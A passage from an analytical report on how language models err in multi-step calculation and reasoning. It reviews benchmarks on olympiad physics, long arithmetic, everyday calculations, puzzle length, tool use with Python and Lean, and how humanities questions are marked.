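The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to notice that the pull supports a little of the block's weight, which is not stated in the question. A solver who misses this finds a maximum friction of 0.5 × 19.6 = 9.8 newtons, concludes that the block stays still and answers zero, without making any arithmetic errors.

Checking the work helps less here than in pure mathematics. In the square-root equation from DeepSeek's example, a solver can catch a false solution by substituting it into the original equation. In the block problem, the same check only confirms that the answer fits the wrong equation the solver chose.

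### How far behind is olympiad physics?

For *PHYSELITE*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,586 olympiad-level physics problems from the training materials of 15 prize-winning Chinese secondary-school students. They chose this source because models were less likely to have seen it than published contest papers. The problems come with diagrams and have no answer options, and two thirds of the answers are formulas.

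Grok 4.2 did best of the 18 models tested, with 33.7% of its final answers correct. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 28.1%, GPT-5.2 24.0% and GPT-4o 10.4%. The 15 students averaged 48.5%, but their scores come from their usual training records, so some may have practised these problems before. The model scores are for models from around the start of 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones.

Reasoning helped less reliably than it did in mathematics. The six reasoning models averaged 23.9% and the twelve others 13.6%, but the second group includes several small or old models. Claude Opus 4.6, which ran without its extended thinking mode, beat five of the six reasoning models.

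Xu and colleagues also had three language models score the steps in each solution, giving half marks for partly correct steps. Grok 4.2 earned 47.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 49.6%, well above their scores for final answers. Models often got part of the way through a problem and then went wrong.

In a further test, six models received a second diagram showing how the physical process unfolds. Their answer scores rose by 0.3 to 2.7 points and their step scores by 1.7 to 5.5. Written hints changed answer scores by at most half a point. This is consistent with models having some difficulty picturing the situation, but the gains are too small for that to be the main obstacle.

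Given the importance of diagrams, it is surprising that o3-mini, which can't read images, scored 26.2% from the text alone, more than GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro scored with the diagrams. The wording may usually give enough information, or the newer models may misread the diagrams. The marking could also be at fault, because the three judges, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, were among the models tested.

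Physics was o1's best science by a wide margin on GPQA Diamond, but those questions are multiple choice. The low scores on *DOoM* and *PHYSELITE* came from problems with open answers, many with diagrams, in which the solver must work out which forces, constraints and approximations apply.

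## Which calculation errors remain in reasoning models?

A solution with many steps can go wrong at any of them. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent of one another, and nothing catches them. The chance that all n steps are right is then

P = pⁿ

If errors at different steps are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 100-step solution without error about 37% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy per step, it would do so about 90% of the time.

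Reasoning models also check their work and go back, which changes the formula. Suppose a check catches a wrong step with probability c and never rejects a right one, and the model redoes a rejected step until the result passes. On each try, the step is right with probability p and is wrong but slips through with probability (1 − p)(1 − c). Otherwise the model tries again. The chance that the accepted result is right is therefore

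q = p / (1 − c(1 − p))

and the whole solution is right with probability qⁿ. For 100 steps with p = 0.99:

| Share of errors that the check catches | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 37% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

A check that catches nine errors in ten helps as much as cutting every step's error rate tenfold. Similarly, trying each step three times and keeping the majority result raises each step's accuracy from 99% to 99.97%, so a 100-step solution is right 97% of the time.

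Both methods need the second attempt to be independent of the first. In the friction problem, a solver who forgets that the upward pull supports part of the block's weight will probably forget it again on the second attempt.

### Adding and multiplying long numbers

Long addition is a good test of the formula because its steps are easy and identical. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models on adding two random numbers and writing just the answer. Each model got 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits. Most models already made some errors at 20 digits, and accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

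Two kinds of mistake explain most of the errors:

- In a misalignment, the model shifts one number by a few places before adding. The sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006.
- In a close carry error, the model gets a borderline carry wrong. In 14 + 25, the units add up to 9, so there is nothing to carry, but a model that carries anyway starts its answer with 4 instead of 3.

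Together they account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer, like GPT-3.5's, groups digits in threes from the left, so numbers of other lengths end in a shorter token.

The close carry errors roughly follow the compounding formula. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum are borderline, so a 75-digit sum has about 15 of them. Bie and colleagues assumed that a model gets each one wrong with the same probability, independently of the rest, and used this to predict where the first error would fall. The predictions were close to the real positions for several models, though some made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last borderline column. An error rate of 2% per borderline column would make about a quarter of 75-digit sums wrong.

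Models differ considerably in how they use their written steps when multiplying. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested arithmetic with different amounts of reasoning and counted an answer as correct only if its first 15 significant digits were right.

| Model | Multiplication, little or no reasoning | Multiplication, maximal reasoning | Division, maximal reasoning |
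|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.2% | 64.2% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% | 54.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% | 48.0% |

All four models started from similarly low scores. With maximal reasoning, GPT-5 made almost no mistakes in multiplication, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still got more than half the products wrong. Even GPT-5 scored only 46.8% on exponentiation.

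Newer models need the written steps less. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 gets 98.5% of four-digit multiplications right without writing any working, though selection effects may have distorted that figure. Odd gaps remain. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) asked GPT-5.2 for products with no working. It got every product of two numbers up to 126 right, but answered 127 × 82 with 10,314 instead of 10,414.

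More reasoning can also hurt performance on easy tasks, as it did for one model in *SyntaxBench*. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Ni (2026) ran Gemini 3 on elementary number tasks, such as comparing decimals and adding fractions. On numbers within the usual length range, raising the thinking level from minimal to high lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 86.4% and used about 21 times as many tokens. On longer numbers, the same change raised accuracy from 63.4% to 85.0%.

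### Everyday calculations

Everyday questions to a chatbot, such as those about a loan or a recipe, rarely involve 75-digit sums. For *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues wrote 500 practical questions on topics such as finance, health, physics and construction. In October 2025 they tested five chatbots on them, using the chatbots' ordinary web interfaces.

| Chatbot | Overall | Mathematics and conversions | Physics |
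|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.0% | 83.0% | 43.0% |
| Grok 4 | 62.8% | 76.9% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.0% | 74.1% | 31.3% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 49.4% | 66.7% | 34.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2% | 59.9% | 26.6% |

Rounding or precision problems made up 34.7% of the errors, and calculation mistakes made up 33.4%. Another 13.4% came from a wrong formula, 11.8% from a wrong assumption and 4.7% from using the wrong input. Some of the calculation mistakes are simple slips. For example, when asked for the odds of matching five of six balls drawn from 76, ChatGPT-5 miscounted the possible draws. The correct count is 218,618,940.

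Strict marking lowered the scores considerably. At least four of the seven researchers work for Omni Calculator, a company that publishes online calculators. The answer key for each question was the output of one of the company's calculators, and a reply counted as correct only if it matched that output to the last displayed digit. Gemini calculated a body mass index of 31.874, wrote 31.8 instead of 31.9 and got no credit. If rounding errors had counted as correct, the average score of the five chatbots would have risen from about 54% to about 70%.

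Some of the expected answers also depend on assumptions that the question doesn't state. One question asks how much a 35-year-old will have at 67, starting with $40,000, saving $500 a month and earning 7% a year. The expected answer, $1,009,919.76, treats the monthly savings as a single payment of $6,000 at the end of each year. If each deposit earns interest from the month it arrives, the total is about $1,030,900. Another question asks for the adult weight of a six-week-old puppy that weighs 3 kg. The answer key uses a rule of thumb that multiplies the weekly gain by 52, which gives 26 kg, but DeepSeek used a different rule and was marked wrong.

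The results support a narrower conclusion than the headline scores suggest. Chatbots in late 2025 made arithmetic mistakes on everyday questions, in roughly 15% of their replies if the researchers' labels are right. The company benefits from the paper's recommendation that models use calculators for exact numbers. All five systems now have stronger successors.

### The same problem with different numbers

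A model that has memorised the solution to a problem may fail when the numbers change. GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test by Mirzadeh and colleagues, turned GSM8K problems into templates and filled in new values. Ni recounts that changing only the numbers could lower accuracy considerably. Adding an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of some of the notebooks a customer buys, lowered accuracy by up to 65% in some models.

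Ni reran the test on newer models. GPT-5.4 scored 96.8% on the main version, so the new numbers hardly affected it. Gemini 3 scored 78.2% with high thinking and 26.4% with minimal thinking, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.7%. The low scores seem more likely to come from a fault in the reply format or the marking program than from a failure to apply numerical skills to a story, which is Ni's explanation. Such a failure is hard to believe on problems this easy, since GPT-4o scored 95.8% on the original GSM8K in 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 also did better, at 85.5%, when the problems had an extra clause that should have made them harder.

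*Sci-ρ* (Azmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to school science questions with pictures. Experts wrote 606 templates as short programs, each of which generates ten versions of a problem with different numbers, shapes, colours or patterns. The average score counts every version separately. The worst-case score counts a template only if the model gets all ten versions right. A step score, based on comparison with a reference solution, combines how many of the necessary steps the model included and how many of its own steps were valid. The table gives GPT-5.4's results in English.

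| Subject | Answers, average | Answers, worst case | Steps, average | Steps, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90.3% | 72.4% | 88.0 | 67.8 |
| Physics | 94.6% | 84.6% | 92.2 | 79.2 |
| Chemistry | 94.4% | 78.8% | 93.4 | 79.0 |
| Biology | 72.2% | 47.8% | 81.1 | 60.3 |
| Computer science | 95.4% | 84.6% | 89.4 | 75.1 |

The step score fell least in physics, by 13.0 points, and most in biology, by 20.8. (The paper's text gives 20.2 as the largest drop, but that is the figure for mathematics.) GPT-5.4 was also the judge of these steps, so the step scores are less trustworthy than the answer scores.

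If GPT-5.4 were equally likely to fail every version of every mathematics problem, then by the compounding formula it would get all ten versions right only 0.903¹⁰ = 36% of the time. It did so on 72.4% of the templates, so its errors were concentrated in the remaining quarter or so, where it missed about one version in three. Azmi and colleagues examined what went wrong in 52 templates. GPT-5.4 had misread the figure in 63.5% of them, reasoned wrongly or assumed something the question did not state in 28.8%, and miscalculated in only 7.7%.

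Versions that changed the numbers had the lowest error rate, at 5.5%. One problem asks where the tangent to a parabola is parallel to a given line, and the correct answer is 0.01. GPT-5.4 began with the right method but then went wrong because the point looks as if it lies at zero in the drawing. The fragility Azmi and colleagues measured is therefore mostly a weakness in reading pictures, which is different from the fragility GSM-Symbolic was designed to find.

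### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, June 2025) argued that reasoning models run into the same fundamental limits as conventional ones. The researchers used puzzles that get harder as pieces are added. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The rule for choosing the next move is the same for any number of disks, but the shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length.

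"The Illusion of Thinking" (2025) compares reasoning models with conventional counterparts, such as DeepSeek-R1 with V3, on puzzles of increasing difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, the conventional models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest ones, both kinds scored zero.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply from the same month, disputed the interpretation. It argued that an automatic marker can't tell a model that reasons badly from one that stops because its answer would be too long, that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that solution length is a poor measure of a problem's difficulty. One of its authors credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.

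The table shows how much of the collapse could come from length alone, assuming that a model gets each move right with the same probability, never corrects itself and needs ten tokens to write a move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | All moves right, p = 0.999 | All moves right, p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 90% |
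| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 0% | 4% |

If a model has a 0.999 probability of getting each move right in the Tower of Hanoi, its chance of solving the whole puzzle drops from 77% with 8 disks to 2% with 12. A chart of accuracy against the number of disks would seem to show a sudden loss of ability, although the model is just as good at each move. At 15 disks, the answer would also be too long for many models to write in a single reply.

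Shojaee and colleagues therefore showed that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably write out very long exact procedures, which matters for calculation. Their results do not show that the models failed to understand the puzzles, because small independent slips and output limits would produce the same zeros. The *Comment* showed that some of the zeros are not evidence about reasoning, but not that the models would have got the long solutions right with enough room to write them out. It also suggested accepting other forms of solution, such as a program that prints the moves. However, many textbooks contain a short program for the Tower of Hanoi, so a model could write one from memory.

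Compounding errors don't explain every sudden drop in accuracy. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested seven conventional models on chains of simple operations in which each step uses the previous result. GPT-4o mini got all 50 problems right at four steps and none at five. Its four-step score implies that it was probably right at least 98% of the time on each step, so if its errors were independent, it should have solved more than 90% of the five-step problems. Something else must have changed at the fifth step, perhaps in the generated problems or in how the program read the answers.

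### Easy questions, asked many times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 recent models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related versions, and each model answered every question six times.

The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get all four versions in a family right on each of four tries, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The five best averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

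GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on a single try. If its errors were independent and spread evenly over the questions, it would get 16 in a row right only 70% of the time. It did so 92.4% of the time, so here too the errors are concentrated in certain questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. Retrying or voting would not fix these, because the model makes the same mistake each time. The other half came from questions that a model sometimes got right, where voting could help.

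The scores are lower than they would be on a random sample of easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed in testing. But 16 of the 18 models came out after that selection, so the researchers did not choose questions because those models had failed them.

Few of the errors were in arithmetic. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). One group of 40 families covers arithmetic, sorting, editing strings and following exact rules. In that group, the two best-scoring Gemini 4 models got whole families right 97.5% of the time, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so 98.3% of the time. But only 3 of the 40 families test plain arithmetic.

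### Slips, wrong setups and misreadings

The three studies that sorted errors by cause found very different mixtures.

| Study | Misread picture | Wrong method, assumption or input | Arithmetic | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herambourg and colleagues, five chatbots | Text questions only | 29.9% | 33.4% | 34.7% |
| Azmi and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | 63.5% | 28.8% | 7.7% | Answers within 1% accepted |
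| Kelly and colleagues, 18 models | 73% | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated |

The share of errors that are arithmetic depends heavily on the questions. A test of calculator problems with strict rounding will produce many numerical errors, while a test based on pictures will produce mostly visual ones. The judges also differed, since people sorted GPT-5.4's errors and another language model sorted those in *Humanity's First Exam*.

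Wrong setups make up a similar share in the first two rows, and they were also the main problem in an earlier study where a teacher read every solution. *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (Boye and Moëll, 2025) tested eight models on 50 new word problems that need only school mathematics. The reasoning models o3-mini, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 solved 40, 37 and 36 of them. Only one of these three models' 150 solutions had correct working but a wrong final answer because of a small slip.

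One of the problems asks for the smallest number of dots that can be visible on 37 dice standing on a table. The best arrangement is a square of 36 dice with the ones facing up and the last die against its side, which leaves 95 dots visible. The arithmetic is easy, but o1 put the dice in a line, and several conventional models fitted a formula to the three examples in the question without reasoning about the arrangement. DeepSeek-R1 found the answer after more than 22,000 tokens of reasoning.

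Reasoning models also make errors by misreading the question. In 8% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, the model had solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail, or had accepted a false premise. Smaller models also make copying errors. Of 132 slips in simple text procedures, 111 came from the smallest models. In 42 of the 132, the model worked out the right result but then wrote a different final answer. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) had already found such mismatches, to varying degrees, in all the reasoning models it examined.

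More reasoning reduces arithmetic and rule-following errors much more than vision errors. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on the arithmetic and rule-following families, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on the vision families. If a model counts five mugs in a picture of six, all its later steps start from the wrong number.

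## Do code, calculators and proof checkers remove the bottleneck?

A model with tools can leave exact arithmetic to ordinary software. It translates a question into a program or a formal statement, and the software runs or checks it. This removes nearly all slips in calculation. Most of the remaining errors come from choosing the method, copying the numbers and interpreting the result, which the model still has to do.

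### A word problem written as a program

Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, tried this with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. One problem in GSM8K, the set of primary-school word problems, says that Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels for $3 each, and asks how much money she has left. The worked solution in the prompt is a short Python program, much like this one:

```
dollars_at_start = 23
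number_of_bagels = 5
price_per_bagel = 3
total_price = number_of_bagels * price_per_bagel
answer = dollars_at_start - total_price
```

Python runs the program and gets 8. The prompt doesn't include the 8, so Codex learns from the examples to write the program and let Python calculate the result.

The program also works as a chain of thought. Python accepts any variable names, but replacing the meaningful ones with single letters lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 71.8% to 59.0%. Putting the whole calculation on one line lowered it to 47.8%.

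Most of the benefit came from running the code. When Codex had to state the answer itself right after writing the program, it got 23.2% of the problems right, little better than the 19.7% it got by answering directly. The 2024 experiment that separated planning from execution found the same pattern in a newer model.

*Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) presented nearly the same method at about the same time. The largest gains came on questions about company accounts, where the figures run into millions. On one such test, Codex scored 40.4% with written steps and 64.5% with code. A short loop can also do 50 additions in a row without errors building up.

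### The same problems with larger numbers

To test arithmetic more severely, Gao and colleagues made GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K in which a random number of up to seven digits replaces one number in each question. Codex is long out of date, so its results are now of historical interest:

| Codex, 2022 | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 19.7% | 5.0% |
| Written steps | 65.6% | 23.1% |
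| Python program | 72.0% | 61.2% |

Larger numbers lowered accuracy by 42.5 points when the model wrote out its steps, but by only 10.8 points when it wrote code. In 16 of 25 pairs of written solutions, one with the original number and one with the larger number, the wording was nearly identical, so the main failure was in the arithmetic.

Python multiplies seven-digit numbers as easily as single digits, so harder arithmetic doesn't explain the 10.8-point drop. One likely cause is that many of the altered questions make no sense. In one, a bumper-car rink has 75 cars, of which 9,318,738 are red, and the question asks how many are yellow. Following the question's full wording gives −46,593,607 yellow cars.

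Scores on GSM-Hard have hardly risen since. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), Wu, Lee and colleagues let six open models use a calculator whenever they chose, and none scored above 65%. The 512-token limit on replies may have lowered some models' scores, but absurd questions in the benchmark probably also limit how high a model can score.

### Reasoning models with and without Python

*AgentMath* (2025) lists published scores for two OpenAI reasoning models on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest. With tools, o3's score rose from 88.9% to 98.4% and o4-mini's from 92.7% to 99.5%. Every AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000, so a program can sometimes find it by trying all the cases, without the argument the contest's writers intended.

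Harder problems leave more room for tools to make a difference. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 329 problems, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The models had to give an arrangement that met every condition or state that none existed, and software checked their answers. Each model answered once without tools and once with Python, including libraries that search for such arrangements. The table shows six of the models.

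| Model | Without tools | With Python | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% | +21.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% | +34.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% | +52.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% | +1.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 39.5% | 36.5% | −3.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most partly because its score without tools was low. It ran without extended thinking, and the required JSON format put the solution before the explanation, as in Godoy's prompts. Python gave it both a calculator and its first real chance to work through the problem.

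The scores without tools are also low partly because the researchers kept only problems that at least one leading model had failed. On an easier set, Python raised GPT-5.5's score only from 87.6% to 91.7% and lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 82.7% to 71.8%.

Good results usually took several attempts at writing and correcting code. Each model could call its tools in up to eight rounds. When Pati and colleagues replayed the records only up to the fourth round, accuracy fell by as much as 37 points.

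### Do models call the tool when they should?

A calculator helps only if the model uses it. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, gave four small open models 4,000 arithmetic problems. They counted the calculator as necessary if a model got the problem wrong at least once in ten tries without it.

| Model | Problems that needed the calculator | Share of these where the model called it | Share of the other problems where it called it |
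|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 578 | 76% | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 834 | 30% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,623 | 26% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2,085 | 25% | 31% |

Three of the four models skipped the calculator on at least 70% of the problems where they needed it. Cheng and colleagues could often predict from a model's internal vectors whether it needed the tool. In most of the mismatches between need and use, this signal was correct but the model didn't act on it.

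Larger models also misjudge when to call a tool, though less crudely. On the word problems in GSM-Hard, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and gpt-oss-120B skipped many calls that would have corrected their answers. But when squaring numbers of up to 40 digits, gpt-oss-120B called the calculator 97% of the time and got 99% right. It seems to recognise a hard calculation more easily outside a word problem.

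Training data may explain some of these habits. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, trained models on school problems, with half the solutions in prose and half in code. When each training problem came with only one kind of solution, the models increasingly committed to either prose or code on each new problem, although nothing in the training indicated which to choose.

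Calling the tool more often doesn't guarantee better results. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026), gpt-oss-120B used Python on 99.7% of problems and MiniMax-M2.7 on 66.4%, yet both scored 99.2% on the 2025 AIME.

Unnecessary tool calls can lower accuracy. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) split GSM8K for each model into problems it usually solved without tools and problems it usually failed. With tools available, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 11.9% to 62.9% on the hard group but fell from 98.0% to 86.5% on the easy one. It called tools about equally often in both groups. The comparison exaggerates both changes somewhat, because the runs that sorted the problems also supplied the baseline. If a problem landed in the hard group through bad luck, the model would tend to do better on a second try even without a tool.

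### What a tool cannot repair

Python carries out a wrong plan as faithfully as a right one. Chen and colleagues read 198 wrong answers that their method gave to questions about financial reports. In 47% of them the program used a wrong value, in 33% it had the wrong logic, and in 15% it had both faults. (They judged the other 5% to be correct after all.)

Planning errors also become more common as problems get harder. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) examines a model that plays Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Calculation errors were frequent with both three and four numbers, but planning errors were much more common with four than with three.

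The friction problem from the discussion of physics shows how a program can run perfectly and still give a wrong answer. Someone pulls a 2 kg block with a force of 10 newtons at 30 degrees above the horizontal. The friction coefficient is 0.5 until the block slips and 0.4 once it slides. A model might write:

```
from math import cos, radians
weight = 2 * 9.8
sideways = 10 * cos(radians(30))
max_friction = 0.5 * weight
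if sideways > max_friction:
    acceleration = (sideways - 0.4 * weight) / 2
else:
    acceleration = 0
print(acceleration)
```

The Python program calculates a sideways pull of 8.66 newtons and a maximum friction of 9.8 newtons, so it prints an acceleration of 0. The arithmetic is correct, but the program uses the block's full weight and ignores the upward part of the pull. With that corrected in both places, it prints the right answer, 1.41 metres per second squared.

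A bug can have the same effect. Python's sine and cosine functions expect radians. If the model includes the upward pull but writes cos(30) and sin(30) without converting from degrees, the program again prints 0 and gives no error message.

A correct result may also need interpreting. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a program works out that two trains meet after 2.05 hours, but the answer options are clock times. Counting from 11 a.m., 2.05 hours later is 1:03 p.m., not 1:05.

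Models also sometimes ignore a correct result from a tool. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. Since x² = 2y + 18, the squared distance is y² + 2y + 18 = (y + 1)² + 17, which is smallest at 17. Python returned 17, but the model followed its own reasoning and answered 18. Ignoring correct tool results accounted for at least 15% of the errors for each of the four small models on each of the four tests.

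Code can't supply a missing fact either. A model that doesn't know the formula of calcium sulfite can't calculate its molar mass, and one that miscounts the objects in a picture will pass the wrong number to Python. Web search can supply some facts. When Wu and colleagues made gpt-oss-120B search before describing people, places and other entities, its score for factual accuracy rose from 0.61 to 0.76. GPT-5.5, which already knew more, improved only from 0.85 to 0.86.

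### What a proof checker checks

A proof checker does for proofs roughly what Python does for arithmetic. In Lean, the most widely used one in recent AI mathematics, the author writes both the statement and the proof as code. A very short example is:

```
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a :=
  Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line states that for any two natural numbers a and b, the order of addition doesn't matter. The second proves this by citing a theorem from Lean's library. A small program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement, using only Lean's basic rules, theorems it has already checked and any stated axioms.

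The proof checker Lean rejects a proof that contains a wrong step, and the model can then try again. Small errors therefore don't build up as they do in a long written calculation, although finding a proof that Lean accepts may take many attempts. A proof checker can also provide a verifiable reward for training on proofs, a kind of problem that DeepSeek left out of R1's training.

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what its author meant. For natural numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so the rule a − b + b = a is false for them, since 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. A careless assumption can also leave a theorem with no cases to cover. Lean would accept a proof that every whole number that is both even and odd equals 7, because no such number exists. People therefore still have to read the statement and the definitions behind it. The Lean community blog reported that when the Lean and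 Mathlib communities checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, they certified the formal statement as well as the proof.

In *AI for Mathematics*, Ju and Dong (2026) trace mechanical proof back to the 1950s. Early programs struggled because the number of possible steps grows very quickly as a proof gets longer. Learned models help by suggesting which steps to try. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for example, a language model proposes extra points to draw in a figure, and a rule-based program derives everything that follows from them. AlphaGeometry's successor performs at gold-medal level on olympiad geometry.

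Another system, FunSearch, has a language model write programs that construct mathematical objects, and a separate evaluator scores the results. It found record-breaking examples in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Ju and Dong point out that this approach works only where a clear scoring function exists.

Outside pure mathematics, a proof checker has the same weakness as Python. Lean could certify that the block's acceleration is zero if it were given an equation that leaves out the upward pull.

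### Should tests allow tools?

The main argument for allowing tools is that users want correct answers and rarely care whether Python did the arithmetic. A score without tools can badly misrepresent what a model can do for them. On *MathConstraint*, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked fifth of the 12 models without tools and second with them. Almost nobody needs a model with access to a calculator to add 75-digit numbers unaided, as one test described earlier required.

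Tests that bar tools still measure something useful. Pati and colleagues argue that a test with tools instead measures the ability to turn a problem into a working program within a limited number of rounds. A solver with tools can also hide weak reasoning by searching through every case, which is one reason human contestants can't use calculators in the AIME. A model that can estimate the answer itself is also better able to notice when a program's output is implausible. Some applications have no tools available, or need answers faster than tools can provide them.

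Whether a test should allow tools depends on its purpose. An exam with easy arithmetic and no tools is a reasonable test of whether a model can set up a problem, a skill users need with or without Python. A test meant to predict how well a product will work should leave its tools on and let the model decide when to use them, since the chatbots people used in late 2025 still made arithmetic mistakes on everyday questions. Running the same questions with and without tools, with room for written working both times, would show how much of a model's score depends on its tools.

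## Are humanities questions easier, or only tested and marked differently?

In school exams, history and literature questions mostly test widely published facts or the meaning of a short passage, and an essay can earn credit for the parts that are right. Language models' humanities scores fall sharply when a test requires specialised knowledge or close analysis. Part of the earlier gap between calculation and the humanities therefore came from the questions and the marking, though neither explains all of it.

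### History that fewer people write about

Multiple choice alone does not make history easy. *Large Language Models' Expert-Level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* (Hauser et al., 2024) draws its questions from Seshat, a scholarly database on past societies. Each question names a society and a period and asks about one characteristic, such as writing or irrigation. According to the *HiST-LLM* page from AIMS Lab, a Stanford research group, the benchmark has 36,577 questions with four answer options: present, inferred present, inferred absent and absent.

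The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, reached a balanced accuracy of 46%, and the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 33.6%. Balanced accuracy averages the scores on the four kinds of correct answer, so a model that always picks the most common option gets 25%, the same as guessing. By the guessing formula given earlier, GPT-4 Turbo could answer about 28% of the questions without guessing. An earlier version of GPT-4 scored 94.6% in the human sciences on Brazil's ENEM. Both models are now old, but the contrast shows how much a history score depends on which history the test covers.

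The marking is strict because confusing "present" with "inferred present" earns no marks, even though the two differ only in how direct the evidence is. The results only partly fit the idea that models do better on widely published facts. The more advanced models did worst on Oceania and Sub-Saharan Africa, as expected, but the models did better on earlier periods than on later ones.

In *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, Hutchinson (2026) compared five history benchmarks and found that scores were much lower on open questions than on multiple-choice ones, and much lower on global history than on Western history. Because the benchmarks contain different questions, the comparison can't isolate the effect of answer format.

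### One mistake in an essay and one in a calculation

Suppose a candidate answers two written questions, each worth five points, and makes one mistake in each.

The history question asks why revolution broke out in France in 1789. The marking list has these points:

- the crown was close to bankruptcy;
- the clergy and nobles paid little tax;
- the harvest of 1788 failed and bread became expensive;
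- writers had attacked privilege by birth;
- the king summoned the Estates-General, an assembly that had not met since 1614.

The candidate explains the first four points correctly but writes that the Estates-General met every few years.

The chemistry question is the calcium sulfite problem from the start of this report. It is worth five points, one each for the reaction, the mass of pure sulfite (292.5 g), the molar mass (120 g), the number of moles (2.4375) and the volume of gas (30.0 litres). The candidate forgets the impurities and uses the full 390 g. The rest of the method is right, but the candidate gets 3.25 moles (390 ÷ 120) and a volume of 40.0 litres.

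| Marking rule | Essay | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| A point for each correct element, judging later steps by the candidate's own figures | 80% | 80% |
| A point for each element that matches the official solution | 80% | 40% |
| Full marks or nothing | 0% | 0% |

If the figures must match the official solution, the chemistry candidate loses three points for one mistake in the mass, because the number of moles and the volume both depend on it. The mistake about the Estates-General affects nothing else in the essay. Multiple-choice exams and automatic markers usually apply the harshest rule to calculations, but hardly anyone applies it to essays.

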